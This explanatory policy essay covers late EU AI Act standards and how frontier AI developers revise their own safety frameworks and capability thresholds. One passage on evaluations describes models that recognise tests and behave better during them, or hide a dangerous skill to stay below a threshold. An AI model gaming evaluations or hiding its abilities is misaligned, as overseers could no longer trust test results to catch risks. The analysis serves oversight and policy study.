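The Commission made its request, M/593, in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The deadline was 30 April 2025, but Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, reported that it slipped to August 2025 and then into 2026. The table gives the dates for EN 18286, the quality management standard, which is the only one to have reached the end of the process. The project dates come from Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and the last two dates from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

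| Date | Event | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards | 0 |
| August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | 15 |
| October 2024 | Standards bodies approve the EN 18286 project | 17 |
| February 2025 | Commission reviews all the AI Act drafts | 21 |
| 30 October 2025 | Public enquiry on EN 18286 opens | 29 |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 | 38 |
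| 14 October 2026 | Commission's citation takes effect (Implementing Decision 2026/2274) | 41 |

By autumn 2025, six other drafts were so late that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC intervened. At a meeting on 14–16 October, they asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish them. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the working groups would still see each draft and make final comments, and every draft would still go to public enquiry. But if the enquiry vote was positive, the standard could be published without a final vote. The boards wanted the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

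EN 18286 covers Article 17 of the AI Act, the only article named in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data handling, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. In the standard, "quality" means compliance with the Act, which can surprise people used to ordinary quality management.

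The standard does not cover the detailed requirements of Articles 9 to 15, such as those on risk management, data, logging, human oversight and accuracy. Suppose a company sells software that screens job applicants. It can now use a cited standard to show that it has a sound procedure for testing the software before release, but no cited standard sets how equally the software must treat men and women to pass. An auditor could therefore confirm that the company follows its procedure without learning whether the software treats applicants fairly.

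CEN-CENELEC describes EN 18286 as one of the first in a larger set of standards that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. The committee had reached consensus on a draft logging standard by late 2025. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have cited any of the other standards in the set, and less than a month remained to meet the target of the last quarter of 2026.

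### What the postponement cost

Parliament and the Council responded to the missing standards mainly by postponing the deadline. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect six days before the main high-risk rules were due to apply. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and policing, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned.

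Late standards were only part of the reason. Recital 2 of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) also cites delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for assessing systems. Even if the standards had been complete, some providers would have had no authority or assessor ready to deal with them.

The Commission had originally proposed a more flexible timetable. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, the duties would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support tools were available, or twelve months after for products. They would have begun by the dates in the final law at the latest. An association of small businesses thought the link to standards was necessary. Two telecoms groups wanted the duties to begin a full year after the standards were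 in place, while CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, preferred fixed dates.

Legislators chose the fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around, but the duties will not start earlier if the standards are ready early. Under the Commission's proposal, the Annex III duties would have started before December 2027 if the Commission had confirmed the necessary tools by the end of May 2027. But the proposal would also have given companies that wanted more time a reason to slow the committee down, at least until the final date was close.

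The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not publish a separate impact assessment, because it considered the Omnibus amendments technical, so there is no matching estimate of the harm that unfair recruitment or credit systems could do before the rules apply. Without one, nobody can say whether the savings outweigh the harm. Consumer groups objected to the delay, and other civil society organisations disputed that it was necessary.

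### Why did the standards take so long?

Smith lists several causes of the delay, including the novelty of the subject, the difficulty of reaching agreement in a very large committee, and the standards bodies' limited resources. The Commission's late guidance is another possible cause. The history of EN 18286 helps compare these causes because its dates show which stages took the most time.

Late guidance best explains the slow start. Seventeen of the 41 months passed before the standards bodies approved the project, and the law was unfinished for most of that time. The committee also had to find out whether it could use ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard for AI. In May 2024, the Commission's AI Office indicated that the standard did not fully match the Act.

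The Commission later ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall purpose differed too much from those of the AI Act. Under ISO's general approach, an organisation manages uncertainty about its own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to other people. Smith notes that ISO/IEC 42001 also lets the provider choose among controls, which a harmonised standard may not do. Companies that use ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse some of their work, because the draft of EN 18286 included a table matching the two standards.

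Guidance on the other drafts came late too. The Commission carried out its first full review in February 2025, about two months before the original deadline. It found problems with the standards' scope, their level of technical detail and how they fitted together. An earlier review might have saved the committee some rewriting, although there would have been less text to review.

Novelty better explains why some standards are later than others. Companies have used quality management standards for decades, so EN 18286 could draw on ISO 9001 and the rules for medical devices. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), an article by the law firm CMS, reports that the fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias. Those subjects had much less established practice to draw on, and in some areas, according to Smith, the Commission had asked for standards where no state of the art existed.

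The same drafts also provoked the most disagreement, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from novelty and how much from the need for consensus. Engineers can disagree about bias because they lack evidence or because they have different views of what fairness requires, and more research would settle only the first kind of dispute. EN 18286 took less than nine months from the start of its enquiry to adoption, so formal voting was not the main problem for that standard, at least.

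The evidence for a shortage of experts is indirect. CEN-CENELEC describes JTC 21 as having the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, so the committee had plenty of members, but it may have had too few with the time and knowledge to write the standards. The October measures fit that explanation because the boards handed six drafts to a small group already working on the standards. But no public figures show how many hours members contributed or how many of them drafted text.

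### Cement, radios and medical devices

The novelty of AI does not fully explain why the EU's AI standards were late. According to Smith, the revision of EN 197-1, the European standard for common cements, has taken more than a decade, even though cement technology has changed far less than AI in that time. Something in the European procedure must therefore cause delay even when the subject is well understood.

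The Commission's own review is one possible cause of the delay. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission acknowledged that when it relied on outside consultants to assess standards, quality problems often led to rejections or further revisions. For AI standards, it uses its own staff and checks drafts earlier, which may explain why EN 18286 took only three months from adoption to citation.

Radio equipment is a closer comparison, because its late standards covered a new subject, cybersecurity. The Commission postponed the cybersecurity duties from August 2024 to August 2025, and it cited the EN 18031 series in January 2025, about six months before the duties applied. Smith notes that until the citation, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment. The Commission also attached restrictions. For instance, a product that lets its owner go without a password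 gets no presumption of conformity with the relevant part of the law.

A restricted citation could be useful for AI. If JTC 21 agreed on how to document a dataset but not on an acceptable level of bias, the Commission could cite the standard and exclude the part on bias. Companies would have certainty about some duties while the committee worked on the rest.

Medical devices show what happens when a law starts to apply without enough cited standards. The EU's Medical Device Regulation began to apply in May 2021, and the Commission published its first list of standards for it two months later. In the meantime, companies and assessors treated recent international standards as evidence of the state of the art. This kept products on the market, but a company could not be sure an assessor would accept the standard it had chosen.

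The effect of late standards would depend on the type of AI system. For most uses in Annex III, providers assess their own systems whether or not a standard exists, so they could still sell without one, but with more legal risk. The main exception is biometric systems, whose providers may do their own assessment only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they need an outside assessor. If the remaining standards are still missing in December 2027, providers of biometric systems will probably pay the most.

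### What can the Commission use instead?

The quickest substitute is guidance, which the Commission told the Ombudsman it could issue to fill gaps left by the committee. Guidance is easy to revise, but it creates no presumption of conformity, and courts may read the law differently.

Guidelines may also cover a different question from the missing standard. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* describes a draft that explains which systems the high-risk rules cover. A provider must consider a system's intended purpose before selling it. If several AI systems work together to influence a decision about a person, the provider must consider their combined purpose. This helps a company that builds agents from several models work out whether the rules apply, but not how accurate those agents must be.

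Article 41 of the AI Act gives the Commission a much stronger option, which is to adopt its own technical requirements, called common specifications, through an implementing act. A provider that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as with a harmonised standard, and one that doesn't must show that its own solution is at least as good. The Commission can use this power if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline or deliver a text that does too little to protect fundamental rights. If it later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the specifications.

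In February 2026, the Commission was not planning to adopt common specifications. It preferred standards that reflect the state of the art and agreement among industry and other groups, though it said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. This caution is reasonable because Commission staff would face the same hard questions about bias and accuracy as the standards bodies, with fewer specialists, and companies might spend money complying with specifications that a standard soon replaced.

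But the Commission could start with common specifications for narrow subjects on which experts mostly agree, such as which events a system must log, and leave bias to the committee. By not using Article 41 at all, it also removed most of the pressure on CEN and CENELEC to meet the deadline. For general-purpose models, the EU instead asked independent experts to draft a code of practice.

In practice, little has filled the gap for high-risk systems. Companies have one cited standard on management procedures, some guidance, and more time. CMS advises clients to work meanwhile on measures they will need whatever the final standards require, such as data governance, documentation and bias testing. The advice is sensible, but companies can ignore it without penalty until the duties apply.

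### Speed against consensus

CMS reports that several members of JTC 21 objected to the October 2025 measures, warning that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would weaken consensus and could have serious unintended consequences. Some drafters thought the streamlined process was likely to seriously harm standardisation. Supporters replied that the measures were temporary and that all interested parties could still comment during the enquiry.

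The enquiry remains open, as supporters say, but the measures reduce what it can achieve. When a draft skips the final vote, the committee saves the comments from the enquiry for the next edition. Suppose a hospital or a trade union finds during the enquiry that a test for bias misses older workers. Unless enough national bodies vote against the draft, it will be published with the flaw. If the Commission doesn't catch the flaw in its own review, the test could gain legal effect, and correcting it would then require a new edition and a new citation.

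CEN and CENELEC say that JTC 21 will start on the next edition immediately after publication. If it does, a flawed first edition that arrives soon may be better than a sound one that arrives much later, depending on how quickly the second edition follows. EN 18286 took two years from project approval to citation, so even an ordinary correction could leave a known flaw in place for a long time. A sensible compromise would be to fix serious safety problems before publication and leave the other comments for the next edition.

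The objectors also assume that the normal process is open, which is only partly true. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large technology companies dominated JTC 21. It argued that the Commission should make the standards bodies publish minutes, working documents and members' affiliations.

The Commission replied that more than half of the committee's experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or universities. That figure comes from a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission has no official statistics, and the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so outsiders can't check either side's claim. Even an accurate count would not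 measure influence, because an expert whose employer pays for full-time work on a draft has more influence than one who attends an occasional meeting.

In arguing against disclosure, the Commission said that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI companies, whose technical knowledge the committee needs. This is a fair objection to those rules, but it doesn't justify hiding who the committee's members work for. The Commission also argued that the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling on free access to harmonised standards does not cover draft standards and minutes, because they are not yet part of EU law. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho observed in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided that question.

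Anjinho, the Ombudsman, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. Her office's official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), records that she found no maladministration, concluding that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. But she made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparent procedures. Two days later, her office put that request in the headline of *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

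Publishing affiliations and minutes would take JTC 21 little time, so the Commission could follow her suggestions without much delay. Some companies might speak less freely, and CEN and CENELEC worry about their copyright, but these concerns are stronger for full drafts, which the two bodies eventually sell, than for a list of employers.

### The proposal for a new Standardisation Regulation

On 7 October 2026, a week before the citation of EN 18286 took effect, the Commission proposed to replace the EU's 2012 law on standardisation. It estimates that the changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines, let other specialist organisations contribute to urgent work, and make more use of technical specifications from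 outside the official bodies. It would also clarify when the Commission may fall back on common specifications.

Four years would still have been too slow for the AI Act. Counting from the May 2023 request, a four-year project would end in May 2027, nine months after the main high-risk rules were originally due to apply. EN 18286 was already faster than that. The Commission may count from a different date, but a shorter average development time across all standards would not by itself have prevented the postponement.

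Interim deliverables could help more. Companies could use these documents to support a claim of conformity while a committee is still writing the full standard. JTC 21 might have issued one on logging or dataset records in 2025 while it continued to work on bias. The value of such a document would depend on whether authorities had to accept it and how long it remained valid. Companies might also have to make changes twice, first to meet the interim text and then to meet the final one.

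The proposal also addresses some of the complaints about openness. Standards bodies would have stronger duties to include small companies, civil society, universities and public authorities, and would face new requirements on transparency and accountability. Standards developed under EU law would be free to read in dedicated repositories. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology, welcomed the proposal.

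Clearer deadlines will make little difference unless missing one has consequences. M/593 had a clear deadline, and when it passed, the Commission already had the power to write common specifications. The new regulation would probably work best if each request named the subjects on which the Commission would write specifications if the committee was late, and the date it would start drafting them. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the regulation, which often takes more than a year, so it may come too late for the standards companies need by December 2027.

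## Who updates the rules for the most capable AI models?

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models largely write their own safety rules. California requires large developers to keep a frontier safety framework, which ties safeguards to tests for dangerous capabilities. The EU's code of practice asks the same of companies that sign it. In both places, the authorities decide which subjects a framework must cover and how often it must be reviewed, but the developer writes the content and may revise it.

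Companies that write their own rules can revise them very quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. ISO gives a committee 36 months just to bring one standard to the approval stage. But a company can loosen its rules in a few weeks as well as tighten them.

### How a capability threshold works

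A capability threshold is a rule that if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place. The developer writes the rule before any model can do X, so nobody has to negotiate the safeguard when the capability arrives, however soon that is. Medical device makers do something similar with change control plans, except that the FDA has to approve the plans.

One of Anthropic's current thresholds is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards required for a model that reaches it include filters that check requests and answers for dangerous content, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. Unlike a threshold based on computing power, this rule doesn't go out of date when developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power.

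GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The prospect of a pause gives a team that wants to release a model on time a reason to finish its safeguards. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, someone who helped develop the idea of such policies with METR in 2023 recalls that their first goal was to make companies work on safeguards urgently.

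Some evidence suggests that this worked at least once. Anthropic (2026) says its policy led it to build better filters against weapons content, which it switched on in May 2025 as part of a set of safeguards called ASL-3. It did so as a precaution, when it was unsure whether its models had passed the threshold. This is the company's own account, but outsiders could see that the safeguards existed.

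### What the EU code requires

Under the code, a framework must describe the company's risk tiers, which are levels of danger defined in advance, and the safeguards each tier would need. The company must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has already reached. These estimates could give the EU's AI Office some warning if they are accurate.

The European Commission's text requires a developer to reassess its framework at a fixed interval of 12 months from putting a model on the market, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or the developer's adherence to it, has become materially inadequate. Examples include a serious incident, a near miss, a safeguard that has become less effective and a material change in what a model can do. If a developer gives an existing model new tools that let it work unattended for days, and this materially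 changes the risk, the developer can't wait for the yearly date.

The reassessment must cover the next 12 months as well as the past, and list any cases where the company failed to follow its framework. If the company then updates the framework, it must record what changed and why, with a version number and a date, and give the AI Office unredacted access to the update within five business days of confirming it.

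The developer must also write a report for each model explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, and update it when something materially undermines that explanation. For its most capable models, the developer must update the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when it is about to release a more capable model.

The code also requires the framework to be "at least state-of-the-art", which in principle should stop a company from dropping a safeguard that the best developers still use. But only a handful of companies set the state of the art. If the leading three dropped the same commitment within a year, the AI Office would find it hard to argue that a fourth must keep it.

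The code itself has no fixed revision date. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of such codes as appropriate, particularly as standards emerge. The drafters tried to reduce the need for reviews by asking signatories to interpret the text according to its purpose, so that it covers new kinds of risk that the wording misses. Signing is optional, and Meta declined to sign.

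### What California requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) gives frameworks more direct legal force. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a developer above the law's computing threshold must write, publish and comply with a framework if its corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a "material modification", publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

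The law therefore binds a company to rules that the company can change. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But a developer can lawfully remove a safeguard it finds too expensive, as long as it explains the change within a month and its framework still covers the listed subjects.

DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes that the law doesn't define "material modification", which could matter a good deal. In May 2025, before the law existed, Anthropic narrowed the range of company insiders that its safeguards against theft had to stop, and described this as a minor revision that amended a footnote. A company that took the same view of such a change today might publish no justification for it, even if a security specialist thought the change important.

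A developer's most ambitious promises may also be missing from the document that the law enforces. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and meets the requirements of California's SB 53 through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can drop a promise from the policy without changing the framework. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which gives the voluntary promises some indirect force while they last.

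### What the revisions changed

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first in May 2024. The table shows what major revisions of the three companies' frameworks added and removed.

| Revision | Tightened or added | Loosened or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Time between full evaluations rose from three months to six; overall aims replaced detailed lists of safeguards |
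| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes; two AI research thresholds instead of one | The promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | New research areas, including models that hide their abilities | Persuasion as a tracked risk; a new clause allowed weaker safeguards if a rival lacked them |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing | Protection of model weights against sophisticated insiders |
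| Google DeepMind 2, February 2025 | Recommended security levels for each threshold; an approach to models that deceive their developers | Nothing comparable |
| Google DeepMind 3, September 2025 | A threshold for harmful manipulation; safety reviews before some large internal uses | Nothing comparable |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Public safety goals; risk reports every three to six months; outside review in some cases | The unilateral commitment to pause |
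| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | A trust gained powers over outside review | Nothing clear, though two thresholds got new definitions |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Disclosure of every redaction in a risk report | A narrower AI research threshold; fewer staff see the full reports |

All four of Anthropic's revisions from October 2024 to February 2026 loosened or removed something, and three of them also added something. Counting these changes doesn't establish a trend because they vary in importance, and the commitment to pause mattered far more than a new kind of report. The companies have also disagreed about which risks belong in a framework, with OpenAI removing persuasion five months before Google DeepMind added manipulation.

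Some of the loosening looks sensible. Anthropic found that testing every three months made its teams rush and left them less time to improve their methods, so it doubled the interval to six months. In its review of the first year, it also disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and gave the longer interval as part of the remedy. Anthropic may well have been right about the tests, but the deadline didn't constrain it much if it could respond to a missed one by doubling the interval.

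### The commitment to pause

Anthropic gave several reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Capability levels had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, so its test results were weak support for a public case for action. The US government had shifted its priorities towards competitiveness and growth, and some safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company alone to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the highest security level for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

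Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on the best models. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it will not commit to following the recommendations on its own.

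The frameworks contained exceptions for competition from early on. Anthropic's 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. The 2024 version let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, provided it acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to act. OpenAI's April 2025 clause requires the company to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

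In version 3.0, Anthropic changed its rules so that a delay now depends on what competitors do. Anthropic says it will delay development as needed in two situations. The first is when it has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model (one past the threshold for automating AI research) and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up. The second is when it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's own are worse.

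If three companies have highly capable models and one of them has poor safeguards, neither commitment applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and not all its rivals are careful. This is arguably the most likely situation, and the one in which the public would most want somebody to slow down. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to.

Critics see the rewrite as a broken promise. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers counted more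 than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The critics have a strong point about timing. Competition was already well known in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment, and a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing hurts the company. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while others move ahead, has not yet arisen. On the other hand, it announced the change before reaching the higher levels. It could instead have defined the later safeguards so loosely that it always complied, and few outsiders would have noticed.

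The effect of a pause by one company is also uncertain. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, although no rule required it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Such a small estimate supports both Anthropic's view that restraint by one developer does little and the view that voluntary restraint is no substitute for a law.

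The public goals that partly replaced the old commitments have had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its weapons filters, almost three months early. The goal required the system to do at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's bounty programme combined. This was fairly demanding, but Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result itself.

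### What happened when Anthropic met a threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold for automating AI research. That decision is the best evidence so far of how the rewritten policy works.

A company can meet this threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration". For this, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year's progress amounts to a ninefold increase in effective compute, doubling the rate would produce two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold (9²) increase.

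AI progress is hard to measure that precisely. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 in its August risk report. METR, which saw an unredacted version, calculated that the company's figures implied 1.97. In the example above, that would mean about a 76-fold increase instead of 81-fold, a difference too small for anyone to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

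Anthropic had changed the definition on 8 July, one week before that date. Under the new wording, the threshold isn't met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI. For example, if other sources of progress, such as larger computers, ran short and AI systems doing research made up the difference, AI would be doing much of the work, but the threshold would stay unmet because the pace would look normal. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace wouldn't indicate. That reason is coherent, but this was at least the fourth change to the threshold since Anthropic added it in October 2024, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a company is improving a definition or changing it to avoid meeting it.

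Zinner found the company's eventual decision in an amended share prospectus filed on 10 November, but found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It had admitted in an earlier amendment that it had failed in the past to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, so acting on a forecast is reasonable. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic hasn't published enough of the evidence behind it.

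The consequences are milder than under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy, which committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards and required safeguards beyond ASL-3 for a dramatic acceleration of this kind. Anthropic's plan at this threshold now includes keeping and analysing records of all its critical development work, doing ambitious security research, systematically testing its models' behaviour and publishing progress reports. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

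It is unclear whether the rule on outside review applies yet. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a highly capable model, one that has crossed the threshold. But according to its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, the company doesn't think this model has crossed it. On a strict reading, Anthropic has met the threshold but none of its released models has. In the summary of its plans, Anthropic promises outside review at this point, but according to a footnote, the summary adds no separate commitments.

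### Tests that every model passes

A threshold also needs a test that distinguishes models above it from models below it. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

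A made-up example shows how a test loses its value. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and dangerous models pass a test 99% of the time. If only 10% of harmless models pass, a model that passes has about a 71% chance of being dangerous. Later, harmless models learn enough ordinary biology that 90% of them pass too. The chance that a passing model is dangerous then falls to about 22%, barely above the 20% chance before testing.

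Developers can respond by reversing the burden of proof. Since October 2024, Anthropic has required a positive argument that a model is far enough from a threshold, and it has applied the safeguards when it couldn't make one. The rule then works even when the tests are poor, as long as the company is willing to act on doubt. But decisions also depend more and more on judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier AI research threshold. It conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two auditors could easily disagree about a case that depends on such assessments.

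Another problem is that models that recognise a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models recognise tests, using 1,000 transcripts from tests and real conversations. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Newer models are probably better at recognising tests.

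If a model breaks its instructions in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves in those, testers will measure a rate of 0.2%, and a limit of 0.5% will let the model through. A model might also stay below a capability threshold by hiding a dangerous skill. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its case the chance that models notice evaluations more often than the company believes.

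Developers can make tests more realistic or monitor what models do in actual use. Both help, but neither produces a number that stays comparable from year to year. A framework that specifies a test and pass mark will therefore need frequent revision. One that requires a convincing argument instead can remain unchanged for years, but compliance is much harder to check.

### Evaluators, auditors and the White House accord

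If so much depends on judgement, it helps to have outsiders working inside AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

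METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows both the value and the limits of giving an outside evaluator close access. METR saw private data and freely stated its overall conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but readers can't reproduce its reasoning.

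A bank examiner also works for a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR can publish criticism, but it can't block a new version of the framework or make Anthropic act on a threshold.

The White House has tried to extend outside checks across the AI industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed its Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement with layers of internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met government officials and agreed to the dates listed in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

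| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish its timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

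According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. This aim is useful, and the deadlines are close enough for outsiders to see soon whether the companies met them.

However, the auditors are due a month before the standards they might audit against, and Stan notes that they have no deadline for finishing their work. The standards are internal, so six companies could adopt six different minimums. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as an invitation for companies to press ahead and police themselves. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own standard, but would have no grounds to object if the company lowered that standard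 before the audit.

### How to stop revision from becoming steady weakening

The easiest safeguard is to require published reasons for rule changes, which the EU code, California and Anthropic all do in some form. This lets the public see when rules are loosened. Without Anthropic's public record, few people would know about the evaluations that finished three days late. But Anthropic also published long and candid reasons for dropping its commitment to pause, and publishing them didn't prevent the change.

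None of these rules requires much notice. Anthropic publishes a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it can give no notice at all. The EU's five business days and California's 30 days both start after the decision has been made. A company could instead wait 60 days before putting looser rules into effect, while still tightening its rules immediately. Evaluators and the AI Office could then object before the looser rules applied, and the wait would do little harm unless an existing safeguard was causing harm.

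Requiring outside approval for changes would be a stronger safeguard. At present, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and has had to approve the reviewers. It could plausibly be given a veto over changes that loosen the policy. A regulator would be more independent, but the EU's AI Office would need many more specialists to make such decisions quickly, and slow approval would bring back the delay that company frameworks avoid.

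A complete ban on loosening the rules would probably be too strict. It would have kept the rushed three-month tests, and companies would make fewer promises if they could never withdraw one. Anthropic makes a weaker commitment in its policy, saying it will try not to lower its public safety goals simply because it can't meet them.

A more practical approach would be to control changes to a threshold that a company is close to reaching. For a year after any such change, the company could report its results under both the old and new wording, much as the FDA wants each device update compared with both the original and the latest version. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to state in August whether it had met the April definition of its AI research threshold. That would have taken its staff perhaps a few days, and readers could have judged whether the new wording made a difference.

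California could partly address this by defining a "material modification" as any change that narrows a threshold, removes a safeguard or lengthens the time between tests. But a federal law might override whatever the state decides. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged a leaked draft bill from Anthropic not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

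## What happens to systems approved under the old version?

Organisations keep their existing approvals when a new edition of a standard comes out. A bank certified under the 2013 edition still has its certificate the day after the 2022 edition is published, and a contract that names the old edition still refers to that edition. The new edition affects an organisation only when its certificate expires, its contract changes or a law requires it to switch.

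Standards bodies and regulators control that move with four tools, often in combination.

- During an overlap period, organisations may follow either version.
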